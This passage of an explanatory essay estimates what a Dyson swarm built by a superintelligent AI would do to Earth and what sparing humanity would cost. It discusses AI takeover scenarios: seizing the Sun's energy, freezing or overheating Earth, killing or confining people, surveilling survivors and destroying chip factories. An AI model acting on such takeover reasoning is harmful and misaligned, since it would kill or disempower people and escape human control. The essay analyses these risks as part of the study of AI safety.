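In the same discussion, Sandberg accepted that getting rid of heat was a serious problem that could slow concentrated mining. He said he had come to prefer much lighter collectors, which would need so little material that the largest asteroids could supply it and Mercury would not have to be mined. He was more worried about how to decide how many of each kind of machine to build, and when.

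A collector can be light enough for the pressure of sunlight to balance the Sun's gravity. Wright puts the maximum mass for this at about 0.8 grams per square metre, comparable to the thinnest gold leaf. The limit is the same at any distance from the Sun, because sunlight and gravity weaken at the same rate. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) calculates that a full swarm of such collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun would have a mass of about 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, a tenth of the asteroid belt's. Dyson's version needed the mass of Jupiter, about ten million times more.

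Lighter collectors largely answer the heat objection. At Mercury's distance, a full swarm at the minimum weight would need only about 0.01 per cent of the planet's mass. If Mercury's surface were at 1,000 K, a tenth of the power went into lifting and half the material were usable, the AI could launch that much in about 40 years. A swarm of iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick would weigh ten times as much and take about 400 years to launch, or 45 if half the power went into lifting. The lowest figures are lower limits rather than estimates for a practical design, because a working collector would also need wiring, steering and some way to use the energy. Wright says it isn't obvious what use a sphere as thin as gold leaf would be.

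Asteroids are easier than Mercury to keep cool while being dismantled. An asteroid with a tenth of Mercury's radius and the same density would take a hundred-thousandth of the energy to pull apart, but would have a hundredth of the surface area to radiate heat. The AI could therefore dismantle it a thousand times faster at the same temperature. It could also mine many asteroids at once. Their main disadvantage is their distance from the Sun, since sunlight in the asteroid belt is about fifty times weaker than at Mercury.

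The AI could save more material by putting its collectors nearer the Sun, where they could be smaller. Harry says that a swarm at ten times the Sun's radius would need 0.7 per cent of Mercury's mass to capture 1 per cent of the Sun's output. He seems to have overestimated this, because that much metal would make a complete swarm at that distance, even if its foil were half a millimetre thick. But collectors that absorbed all the light there would reach about 1,500 K, so they would have to reflect most of it or be made of materials that could withstand the heat.

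In his Web of Stories interview, Dyson suggested a different way of taking a planet apart, which was to use an electrical generator to spin it faster and faster until material flew off its equator. This could put more of the energy into motion and less into heat, though nobody has designed the equipment in detail.

Silicon solar panels would require much more material than mirrors. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) considers a partial swarm of panels at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. Peters chose this distance partly for the swarm's effect on Earth's climate. The swarm would turn 4 per cent of the Sun's output into electricity and use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. If Mercury's rock is about 29 per cent silicon throughout, as Smith reports for its crust, the planet contains only around 3 × 10²² kilograms of silicon. An AI that chose this design would have to mine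 larger planets as well.

### Would the swarm survive?

Collectors on crossing orbits can collide, and the fragments can hit other collectors. *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that if nobody steered a full swarm and its orbits became random, it would "immediately self-destruct". For this reason, Harry doubts that anyone could maintain a large swarm over very long periods.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider the problem manageable because the collectors would have plenty of energy for small course corrections. *Ground to Dust* (2025) notes that repair robots or automatic guidance could keep a swarm intact, but they would have to work for millions of years, and some material would still be lost as dust. According to *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026), some arrangements could stay in place without steering, including a dense cloud of reflectors held up by the pressure of sunlight,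 though this result comes from a simple model.

The collision studies are mainly about whether astronomers could find swarms that aliens built long ago. An AI still using its swarm would have good reason to maintain it, and the swarm could affect Earth long before it was a million years old.

### Taking matter from the Sun itself

The Sun contains more than 99 per cent of the solar system's mass. In 2025, some writers on AI risk argued that a superintelligence would want this matter as well as the Sun's light, because how much it could compute would ultimately depend on how much matter it had. On this view, it would probably turn at least half of the Sun into machines within 10,000 years.

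Engineers call removing matter from a star "star lifting". In Harry's version, a Dyson swarm focuses sunlight on a small part of the Sun's surface until the gas there is hot enough to escape. Harry wants to use this to slow the Sun's ageing and keep Earth habitable for longer. With 1 per cent of the Sun's output, the swarm could remove 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year. At that rate, removing half of the Sun's mass would take 20 billion years.

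Lifting a kilogram from the Sun's surface takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules, roughly 20,000 times as much as lifting it from Mercury. Removing half the Sun would therefore use about 16 million years of its output. To do it in 10,000 years, an AI would need another source of energy with about 1,600 times the Sun's power.

Fusion could in principle provide the energy to lift matter from the Sun. Turning a kilogram of ordinary hydrogen into helium releases about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ joules, enough to lift more than 3,000 kilograms. But nobody has built a reactor that fuses ordinary hydrogen, which reacts so slowly that even the Sun's core produces less heat per kilogram than a human body. An AI would also have to get rid of the waste heat from reactors that together produced more power than the Sun. The 10,000-year forecast depends on a superintelligence solving these problems, and no published design shows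 how it could. A Dyson swarm would not require these reactors or any of the Sun's matter.

### What people can already do

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method "exploratory engineering", which means working out what known physics allows even if nobody can build it yet. They assume that people will eventually be able to replicate any natural process and automate any task they can perform. Some parts of their plan are much more developed than others.

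| Step | What people have done | What nobody has done |
|---|---|---|
| Reach Mercury | Put a spacecraft in orbit around it | Landed working equipment |
| Mine and refine metal | Done both on Earth at a huge scale | Run a mine on another world |
| Launch material without rockets | Fired small projectiles with electromagnets | Put cargo into space this way |
| Collect sunlight and beam power | Run solar panels in space and sent small amounts of power by microwave and laser | Sent industrial amounts of power between orbits |
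| Steer the collectors | Controlled thousands of satellites around Earth | Coordinated enough collectors to surround a star |
| Build more of everything | Automated many factories | Made an industry that copies itself without people |

Most of the physics in the first five rows is well understood. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could already set up a small mine on Mercury and turn the material it launched into solar collectors, though at great expense. The last row is the hardest to judge, and the timetable depends on it. Even if only a millionth of each new collector's mass had to come from Earth, a full swarm as heavy as the one in their plan would need more than 10¹⁷ kilograms of material from Earth, over a thousand times what people now extract in a year.

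## What would a Dyson swarm do to Earth?

A complete Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would leave Earth in the dark, but whether Earth also got cold would depend on what the AI did with the energy. People often assume that Earth would freeze. The online question *How long to freeze a planet?*, for example, asks only how long this would take if someone built an opaque shell around the Sun at that distance.

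### Where the Sun's energy would go

A swarm can't keep absorbing energy without giving any off. If one with half of Mercury's mass stored the Sun's whole output as heat, it would warm by about 5 °C a second and begin to melt within minutes. Unless it sends energy away in some other form, it has to radiate heat as fast as it absorbs sunlight:

L = 4πR²σT⁴

L is the Sun's output, R is the swarm's distance from the Sun, T is its temperature and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. At Mercury's distance this gives

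T = [(3.8 × 10²⁶ W) / (4.2 × 10²² m² × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)]^¼ ≈ 630 K

or about 360 °C. A larger swarm would be cooler, but *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) points out that its total radiation would still equal the star's. Dyson made the same point in 1960, when he described a dark object "radiating as copiously as the star which is hidden inside it".

Earth would still receive about 1,360 watts per square metre, but nearly all of it would be infrared. At about 360 °C, the swarm would not be hot enough to glow visibly. It would look like a black disc 46 degrees across in the daytime sky. Earth would get about a ten-billionth of the visible light it gets today, or some 1/20,000 of the light of a full Moon.

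### What the atmosphere would do

Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it, mostly from clouds and ice. Both absorb most infrared at the wavelengths the swarm would emit, so Earth might take in up to 340 watts per square metre, compared with 238 today.

The ground could still get colder. Most of the sunlight that Earth absorbs passes through the air and heats the surface, and greenhouse gases then slow the heat's escape. The same gases would absorb much of the swarm's infrared before it reached the ground. Dyson noted that air is transparent to wavelengths of 8 to 12 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), but only about a fifth of the radiation from a swarm at 630 K falls in that range. Perhaps another seventh would get through in narrower transparent bands, and clouds would block some of both.

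A simple model treats the atmosphere as one layer that absorbs all infrared and radiates equally upwards and downwards. To balance the incoming energy, the layer must send 340 watts per square metre to space, which it does at 278 K. It sends the same amount down to the ground, so the ground also settles at 278 K, or 5 °C, compared with today's average of 15 °C. If thin air high up absorbed the swarm's infrared but let heat from the ground escape, only half of the 340 watts would reach the surface, which would settle at about −39 °C.

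These figures are crude and would be higher if infrared reached the ground directly. They suggest that much of Earth could freeze, though it would stay far warmer than a planet with no sun. Spreading ice normally amplifies cooling by reflecting sunlight, but this feedback would be missing because ice would absorb the swarm's infrared.

### When Earth would get much colder

Earth would cool much further if most of the energy left the solar system without first turning into heat. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, Wright (2023) explains that a swarm used for computing must radiate all the energy it absorbs, because computers turn their power into heat. Energy sent away as a radio or laser beam doesn't warm the swarm. If the swarm did this as efficiently as physics allows, its temperature would be

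T = T\* × (R\*/R)^⅔

where T\* is the temperature of the Sun's surface, 5,772 K, and R\* is the Sun's radius. At Mercury's distance, the swarm would be at about 300 K and would radiate only 5 per cent of the Sun's output as heat. Earth would then cool to around −140 °C. Carbon dioxide would freeze out of the air at that temperature, but nitrogen and oxygen would not.

An AI would struggle to store the energy instead. *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) considers only one lasting method plausible, which is to turn the energy into matter, such as antimatter. The Sun's output is equivalent to about four million tonnes of matter a second. Lifting matter out of the Sun could also use up the energy for millions of years.

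The swarm could also radiate its heat in chosen directions. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) suggests that builders might hide a swarm by pointing its waste heat away from observers. An indifferent AI would have no reason to hide, but it might aim its radiators away from the planets' orbits to keep its own machines there cool, which would also keep the waste heat from reaching Earth.

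Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, expects the swarm that Armstrong and Sandberg propose to freeze Earth's surface within months and cool it towards the temperature of the cosmic background, about 3 K. This conflicts with her own energy figures, in which the swarm turns a third of the sunlight into useful work and the rest into waste heat. Even if the useful third left the solar system, Earth could still absorb about 227 watts per square metre, nearly as much as today, provided the waste heat spread evenly. If the AI used that third for computing near the Sun, most of it would become heat too.

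Drescher also expects the oceans to take centuries to cool. That is probably too fast, even if most of the energy did leave, because the ice on top would insulate the water below. With the surface at −140 °C, the first kilometre of ice would take roughly 12,000 years to form.

### Why plants would die

Warmth from the swarm wouldn't keep plants alive. In photosynthesis, chlorophyll absorbs light in packets called photons, and each photon must carry enough energy to move an electron. A photon of red light at 680 nanometres carries about 1.8 electronvolts, while one at 4.6 microns, where the swarm's radiation peaks, carries 0.27. Extra infrared photons don't make up the difference, because their energy turns into heat before the plant can combine it.

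A few microbes can live on very faint light. In 2005, Thomas Beatty and colleagues described a photosynthetic bacterium from a Pacific seafloor vent, where the only light comes from water about as hot as the swarm would be. It seems to grow extremely slowly and it produces no oxygen, so nothing like it could replace forests, crops or plankton.

Some sunlight might leak through the swarm, though. If collectors follow random orbits, some pass in front of others and leave gaps elsewhere. When their combined area is τ times that of the sphere they occupy, a fraction e^(−τ) of the sunlight escapes. Wright calculates that the best value of τ for a swarm that captures most of a star's light is "a few". About 14 per cent of the light gets through if τ is 2, and about 5 per cent if τ is 3. At 5 per cent, algae and some shade plants might survive, but most crops would barely grow.

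A swarm much closer to the Sun would also be hot enough to glow. At ten times the Sun's radius it would reach about 1,800 K and give Earth roughly 1 per cent of its present visible light, mostly red.

### Food, oxygen and survivors

If the swarm blocked all sunlight, crops would stop growing at once and die within weeks or months. The world stores roughly 900 million tonnes of grain. At 0.6 kilograms per person per day, that would feed eight billion people for about six months if none went to animals. Livestock and other stored food would add some time, but most people would probably starve within a year or two.

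Oxygen would last much longer. The decay of every living thing and all the organic matter in soil would use less than 1 per cent of the oxygen in the air. Eight billion people would take nearly half a million years to use up the rest by breathing.

The same grain could supply 80 million people, 1 per cent of today's population, with enough calories for about 50 years if they kept it dry and no one else ate it. They would need other sources of vitamins and protein. To survive longer, they would have to make food without sunlight.

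People could grow crops under lamps. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, so if only 2 per cent of the electricity ended up as edible calories, feeding one person would take 5,000 watts. The world's present electricity supply could feed about 700 million people this way if it were used for nothing else. Some bacteria grow on hydrogen, which people can make from water and electricity. Growing these bacteria for food might turn 10 to 20 per cent of the electricity into edible calories. That would take only 500 to 1,000 watts per person, but the world would have to build the factories first.

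A small community with nuclear or geothermal power could survive the loss of sunlight, at least if Earth got no colder than Antarctica is today. It would need spare parts, fuel and medicine, and the AI would have to leave the community's equipment alone. Darkness alone could kill almost everyone quickly, but humans would go extinct only if such communities also failed.

### A swarm outside Earth's orbit

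A swarm farther from the Sun than Earth would not block Earth's sunlight, but it would radiate some of its heat back inwards. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, Peters calculates that such a swarm, if complete, would warm Earth by 140 °C. That would raise the planet's average temperature to about 155 °C.

A simple calculation gives a similar result for a sphere just outside Earth's orbit. Inside a complete sphere that absorbs all the Sun's light, Earth receives infrared from every direction at an intensity of L/(4πR²), where L is the Sun's luminosity and R is the sphere's radius. In the simplest model of the atmosphere, Earth's surface must radiate that much more. The warming falls quickly as the sphere gets larger.

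| Distance of the complete sphere from the Sun | Extra infrared at Earth (watts per square metre) | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Just outside Earth's orbit | 1,360 | 131 °C |
| 2.13 times Earth's distance | 300 | 44 °C |
| Jupiter's distance | 50 | 9 °C |
| Saturn's distance | 15 | 3 °C |

Earth now absorbs about 44 watts per square metre less than the limit for a runaway greenhouse effect. A complete sphere at Jupiter's distance from the Sun might add enough heat to boil the oceans eventually. However, some of this heat would arrive in the upper air, so the limit might not apply in the same way.

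Peters concludes that life on Earth could survive only if the sphere extended beyond Earth's orbit, and even then people would need to control the planet's temperature. His partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would warm the planet by less than 3 °C. pv magazine reports that the swarm would cover 22 per cent of the sphere, and that its panels would have a black outer layer to keep them cool. This layer would presumably also reduce Earth's warming by sending more of the heat outwards. If the panels radiated equally from both sides, Earth would receive about 30 watts per square metre from them and warm by 5 or 6 °C. The magazine's conclusion that a sphere beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life is therefore too reassuring.

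An AI might prefer to build closer to the Sun. A sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun has 30 times the area of one at Mercury's distance. Colder computers can do more computation with the same energy, but Wright calculates that doubling a sphere's mass to make it larger and colder would increase its computing by only about 20 per cent.

### How quickly the light would fade

If the number of collectors doubled at a steady rate, people on Earth would notice little change for most of the construction. The table assumes the AI spreads the collectors evenly and that they don't shade one another. The first doubling time is the average implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year plan.

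| Doublings left | Sunlight lost | Time left if doubling takes 6.8 months | If it takes one year | If it takes five years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.7 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| 7 | 0.8% | 4 years | 7 years | 35 years |
| 5 | 3% | 2.8 years | 5 years | 25 years |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.7 years | 3 years | 15 years |
| 1 | 50% | 7 months | 1 year | 5 years |

With ten doublings left, the loss of sunlight would be about as large as the Sun's normal variation over its 11-year cycle. Satellites could measure it, and telescopes could probably see the construction much earlier. Drescher estimates that sunlight would barely change through year 27 of the 31-year plan and would be down by a few per cent in year 28, with most of the loss in the last two or three years. This agrees well with the table. But if Mercury's heat slowed construction, the swarm would grow linearly in the later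 stages and the light would fade more gradually.

Earth could go dark earlier if the AI placed its collectors unevenly. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, all the sunlight that reaches Earth over a year passes through a band covering about 0.7 per cent of the sphere. If the AI filled that band first, it could black out Earth about seven doublings before it finished the swarm. If it left the band empty, Earth would keep its daylight.

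### Would heat or darkness come first?

Industry on Earth would reach the runaway greenhouse limit after its power use doubled about ten times, and mass deaths from heat could begin somewhat earlier. A complete swarm would supply about 19 trillion times as much power as humanity uses now, which takes 44 doublings. If Earth's industry took part in that growth, Earth would become dangerously hot more than 30 doublings before the Sun went dark, or over three decades before at one doubling a year.

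A partly built swarm could overheat Earth while it was still far too small to dim the Sun noticeably. Balbi and Lingam note that solar power alone can exceed their limit for Earth if mirrors or panels in space direct extra sunlight to the surface. Beaming down enough power to reach the runaway greenhouse limit would take less than one part in ten billion of the Sun's output.

Darkness would come first only if nearly all the growth happened off Earth. When the swarm was half complete, Earth's share of the total power would have to be below about one part in ten billion. This is possible if the AI starts with a small group of machines on Mercury and lets industry on Earth grow slowly. If the swarm took 31 years to build, Earth's industry would have to take more than about three years to double, and if the swarm took 55 years, more than about five and a half. At today's growth of roughly 2 per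 cent a year, doubling takes 35 years.

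## What would it cost to keep Earth habitable?

An AI that spared Earth would give up some sunlight, matter and time, and would have to make sure that the surviving humans did not become a threat. The size of this sacrifice depends on how much the AI already has.

### Leaving a gap for sunlight

Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight with area πR², where R is the planet's radius. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance from the Sun, d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore

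πR²/4πd² = R²/4d² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Yudkowsky uses the same share in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024).

A gap in the swarm could be this small only if it moved with Earth. Drescher also considers a fixed ring, left open all the way along Earth's orbit. The ring is 2R wide and 2πd long, so its share of the sphere is

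(2R × 2πd)/4πd² = R/d ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

which is nearly 100,000 times as much.

Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is 109 times as wide as Earth. If the swarm were at Mercury's distance, a gap covering 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it would leave only a tiny piece of the Sun visible from Earth, which would get about 1/30,000 of its normal daylight. For the whole Sun to be visible, a moving gap would have to cover about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm, and a fixed ring-shaped gap about 0.7 per cent. Most of the light passing through would miss Earth, and the AI could recover it, but only by building more collectors farther out.

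Drescher suggests that simple mirrors with no steering could leave the ring open. This doesn't work for mirrors in ordinary orbits, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice or lies within it. Collectors would have to turn edge-on as they crossed, or hover on the pressure of sunlight. Drescher also points out that failed collectors would drift into the gap, so the AI would have to keep it clear for as long as the swarm lasted. An AI that already steered its collectors to prevent collisions might find this easy.

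Even with the gap open, Earth could overheat, because it would receive the swarm's infrared as well as sunlight. It might absorb nearly 580 watts per square metre, about twice the limit for a runaway greenhouse effect. The AI would have to aim its waste heat elsewhere or shade Earth from it. By a rough calculation, a reflective shade 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, with a hole in the middle for sunlight, would need about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's area. That is a very small part of the swarm, but a far larger fraction than the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

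### Keeping people alive without keeping Earth

Human bodies need much less energy than it takes to keep the planet sunlit. Yudkowsky notes that a person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. The 800 gigawatts covers only the energy in their food. Growing the food under lamps, at 5,000 watts per person, would take 4 × 10¹³ watts, or twice humanity's present energy use. A complete swarm could supply this with one part in ten trillion of its power.

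*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ranks three options by the resources they would take. Preserving Earth would take the most, keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and keeping only "uploads", or computer copies of their minds, would take the least. Its guess is that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, while uploads might take a trillionth. An AI that wanted people to survive could still destroy the biosphere and keep them in shelters, because that would take fewer resources than preserving Earth.

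### Leaving Earth's matter alone

Jupiter has the mass of 318 Earths, and all the planets together have the mass of about 447. Earth is thus only 0.2 per cent of the total. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares this with the share of Earth's land that people set aside as national parks. But most of Jupiter and Saturn is hydrogen and helium, which are little use for building machines. Among the four rocky planets, Earth has about half the mass:

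6.0 / (0.3 + 4.9 + 6.0 + 0.6) ≈ 0.5

with masses in units of 10²⁴ kilograms. An AI that wanted rock and metal would give up one part in two by sparing Earth, compared with less than one part in two billion for an AI that wanted only sunlight.

Whether the AI would need Earth's matter depends on what it was building. It could capture all the Sun's light with a swarm of solar collectors made from Mercury alone, without using Earth's matter. But if it wanted as much computing equipment as possible, it might use up Mercury, Venus and Mars and still want more material.

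The AI could then turn to Uranus and Neptune, which together have the mass of about 32 Earths and probably consist mostly of elements heavier than helium. Lifting a kilogram out of either planet takes roughly four times as much energy as lifting one from Earth. Replacing Earth's mass this way would use about six weeks of the Sun's output, compared with about one week for taking Earth apart. These estimates leave out the machinery and the difficulty of getting rid of heat, but they suggest that an AI with a full swarm could find substitutes for Earth. Sparing Earth would permanently limit what the AI could build only if it eventually used all the other matter in the solar system.

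### How long would the AI have to wait?

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that keeping Earth liveable would slow an AI's development by "more like a month than a year". He says people who expect extremely fast progress should expect a delay of hours or days. He estimates that killing humans could gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion more resources. Redwood Research expects a delay of less than a month, and very probably less than a year.

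Neither estimate of the delay comes from a model of industry, but the limits on waste heat can be used to check them. An AI protecting people might stop adding industry on Earth at about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, which would cause 1 to 3 °C of warming. An AI protecting only its machines might continue to 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, where the runaway greenhouse begins. The AI protecting people would therefore have to carry out in space about three and a half doublings of industry that the other could complete on Earth.

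If industry grew as fast in space as on Earth, there would be no delay. If it doubled every two years in space and every year on Earth, the delay would be about three and a half years. The delay would be as short as a month only if each doubling took at most nine days longer in space than on Earth. Christiano's guess therefore seems too low for an industry that doubles every year, unless building in space is almost as easy as building on Earth. It is more plausible if doublings take days or weeks.

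### Turning a delay into lost galaxies

If an AI wants to spread as far as possible, starting later puts some galaxies out of its reach. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so even light leaving now would never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, which astronomers call the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it, although people can still see light they emitted long ago.

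According to the philosopher Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, the region that anything from Earth could still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Measured on a grid that expands with space, its radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost in a year is

3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

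or roughly one part in five billion. This comes to about three galaxies a year. A month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy on average, and a delay of three and a half years loses about ten. All these shares fall within or below Christiano's range.

The share hardly changes if the AI's spacecraft travel more slowly than light, because the region they can reach and the amount lost shrink in proportion. Ord's figures assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating. If the acceleration stopped, there would be no event horizon, and a delay need not put any galaxy permanently out of reach.

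Ord argues that waiting even a million years could be worthwhile if it slightly improved the spacecraft or their chance of success. By the same reasoning, a patient AI might lose nothing by protecting Earth while it perfected its designs. An AI that never left the solar system would also lose little by waiting. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, so a year without a swarm would waste about one five-billionth of its remaining light.

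### When the same delay is expensive

These small shares apply only to an AI that values distant results as much as immediate ones and has no rivals. The table compares such an AI with one that values rewards 5 per cent less for each year of delay, and with one that has a rival of equal size. In the last case, both AIs' industries double every year until the faster AI has claimed everything, and the AI that waits gets a share proportional to its size.

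| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost by a patient AI | Value lost at 5% a year | Share kept against an equal rival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.01% | 49.95% |
| One month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.4% | 48.6% |
| One year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5% | 33% |
| Ten years | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 40% | 0.1% |

Even slight impatience could make the delay matter to an AI. Redwood Research says that a slight wish to keep people alive may not be enough if a month's delay loses the AI much more than a millionth of what it values. At a discount rate of 0.0012 per cent a year, a month's delay would lose it about a millionth. But Redwood points out that impatient AIs would also have less reason to take over, since much of the reward would come late.

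Rivalry makes speed valuable even to a patient AI. Christiano observes that going a few days faster may gain AI systems as a whole almost nothing, but let one of them take a much larger share from the others. He considers such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. The rivals could avoid the loss by all agreeing to spare Earth, but they would need to trust or check one another.

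### Guarding against the people who remain

Soares argues in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?* that taking people apart sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop them building a rival superintelligence, especially while they try to evade the monitoring. Christiano replies that a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the danger to almost nothing with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter says the AI could run several superintelligent "AI police" for every person, because they would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep people alive.

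The answer to this dispute depends largely on the size of the AI's industry. A trillionth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10¹⁴ watts, or about 48,000 watts for each of eight billion people. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so this could plausibly power a great deal of surveillance. By contrast, a trillionth of humanity's present energy use is only 20 watts for the whole world.

If guarding each person took 1,000 watts, guarding everyone would take 8 × 10¹² watts. That is about 40 per cent of the power humanity uses now, but only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of a complete swarm's. Soares's argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that has only just taken over, and Christiano agrees that a weak AI might find killing most people the easiest way to win. Such an AI could also destroy computer chip factories instead of watching everyone. A commenter on Soares's post suggests something similar, but warns that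 most people depend on modern supply chains and might die without them.

### Costs early and late

In the table, "early" means all the AI's industry is on Earth and uses 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about a hundred times what humanity uses. "Late" means the AI has a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun. The shares are fractions of different totals, so they can't be added.

| What sparing Earth requires | Early cost | Late cost |
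|---|---|---|
| Limiting heat | About 90% of the power the AI could use on Earth before a runaway greenhouse | A shade with about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's area |
| Leaving sunlight | At least a tenth of the land, to keep solar panels off crops | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output at minimum; 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for a simple moving gap; 0.7% for a fixed ring |
| Leaving matter | Little, if the AI digs deep mines in a few places | 0.2% of the planets' mass, but half the mass of the rocky planets |
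| Waiting one year | Half the industry it would otherwise have at any given time, if industry doubles every year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's remaining light |
| Guarding people at 1,000 watts each | 0.4% of its power | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its power |

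## Would a superintelligence pay that cost?

An AI with a complete swarm could spare Earth by giving up a tiny share of what it had. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone, because the solar system is so large that it would have no use for one small planet. Yudkowsky says this argument is common among effective accelerationists, and he wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* to argue against it.

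He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion. Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77. Arnault could give you $77 without noticing, but that is no reason for you to expect it. Even if Arnault gave away his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about two billion gifts, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend $77 on.

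The analogy shows that an AI would need a reason to leave Earth its sunlight, even if it lost little by doing so. An AI that gives no weight to human survival does slightly better by taking the sunlight, however big the Sun is. Yudkowsky says he means the analogy to show only this, and it is enough to refute the argument that an AI would spare Earth because the Sun is so big. It doesn't settle whether the AI would have some other reason to spare people. The analogy also understates what the AI would give up, because it counts only sunlight. If the AI also had to shade Earth from the swarm's heat, the equivalent amount for Arnault would be about $5 million.

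One commenter on the essay proposed a different analogy. In it, you own a company that earns $77 a year, and Arnault seizes it and builds his fortune from it. You then ask him for $77 a year so that you don't starve. Many people would expect him to agree, because you are asking to keep something you already had. People already have Earth's sunlight, so the AI would be taking it from them. But this distinction matters only to an agent that thinks taking is worse than not giving, and an indifferent AI would not think that.

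The size of the solar system affects how strong an AI's motive to keep people alive would have to be. Someone who would never spend $5 million on a stranger might spend $77. Similarly, an AI with a very weak reason to keep people alive might act on it, provided it had no stronger reason to do the opposite.

### Could people pay for their survival?

People might offer the AI something in return for their sunlight. The usual argument for this is that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The economist David Ricardo published this principle, the law of comparative advantage, in 1817. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

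| Hours of work needed to make | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |

Suppose Freedonia can make both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, and each country wants 30 of each. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, both get what they want after 25 hours of work in Freedonia and 45 in Sylvania. Similarly, people might find something to sell to an AI that could do every job better than they could.

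The same example shows why trade might not keep them alive. A Sylvanian can make one hot dog an hour and trade it for two buns, instead of making 1.5 buns in that time. But Freedonia can make a hot dog in 36 minutes, during which it could otherwise make 2.25 buns, so it will never trade more than 2.25 buns for one. If a Sylvanian needs three buns for each hour of work to survive, Freedonia won't offer enough. Under Ricardo's law, trade makes the Sylvanian better off than working alone, but it may not provide enough to live on.

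The law also assumes that each side keeps its property. If Sylvania's land is worth more to Freedonia than Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia may gain more by taking the land. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans did not find peaceful trade with Native Americans more profitable than taking their land.

Horses are the standard example of workers whose labour stopped paying for their upkeep. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) describes how engines, especially tractors, reduced the need for draft horses, and owners sold many of them for slaughter. Horses could still pull ploughs, but on most farms their work was no longer worth more than the feed, stabling and farmer's time it required.

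Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that people would fare better than horses did. He says engines could replace horses completely, while AI and people are good at different things. Unlike horses, people can also become more productive by using new machines. And because people own the AI systems, he argues, they will spend some of the profits on things that other people make. In 2026, Econlib published a similar argument that because computing power is scarce, machines will specialise in what they do best and leave other work to people.

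These arguments assume an economy that people still control. After an AI takeover, people would no longer own the AI, and it would decide which machines they could use. If computing power were scarce enough for the AI to want human help, the energy that keeps people alive would be scarce too, and the AI would have a reason to take it.

For people to be useful enough to keep alive, each would have to be worth more to the AI than the computers it could run on the same power. Growing one person's food under lamps takes about 5,000 watts. A human brain runs on about 20, so if the AI could build computers as efficient as brains, it could run 250 of them on that power. Leaving Earth its natural sunlight would use far more, about 21 million watts per person. Solar panels that captured only a fifth of that could run roughly 200,000 artificial brains.

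Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners, or into machines it didn't have to pay. Before then, trade might well protect people, since the AI would still need them to run its mines and power stations.

People might also deter an AI from killing them by threatening to do damage in return. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that an AI has to compare trade with everything it would lose by fighting, including through any damage people could do. This gives an AI a good reason to bargain only while people still have weapons and control of infrastructure, and most of the construction would take place after they had lost both.

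### Would slight kindness be enough?

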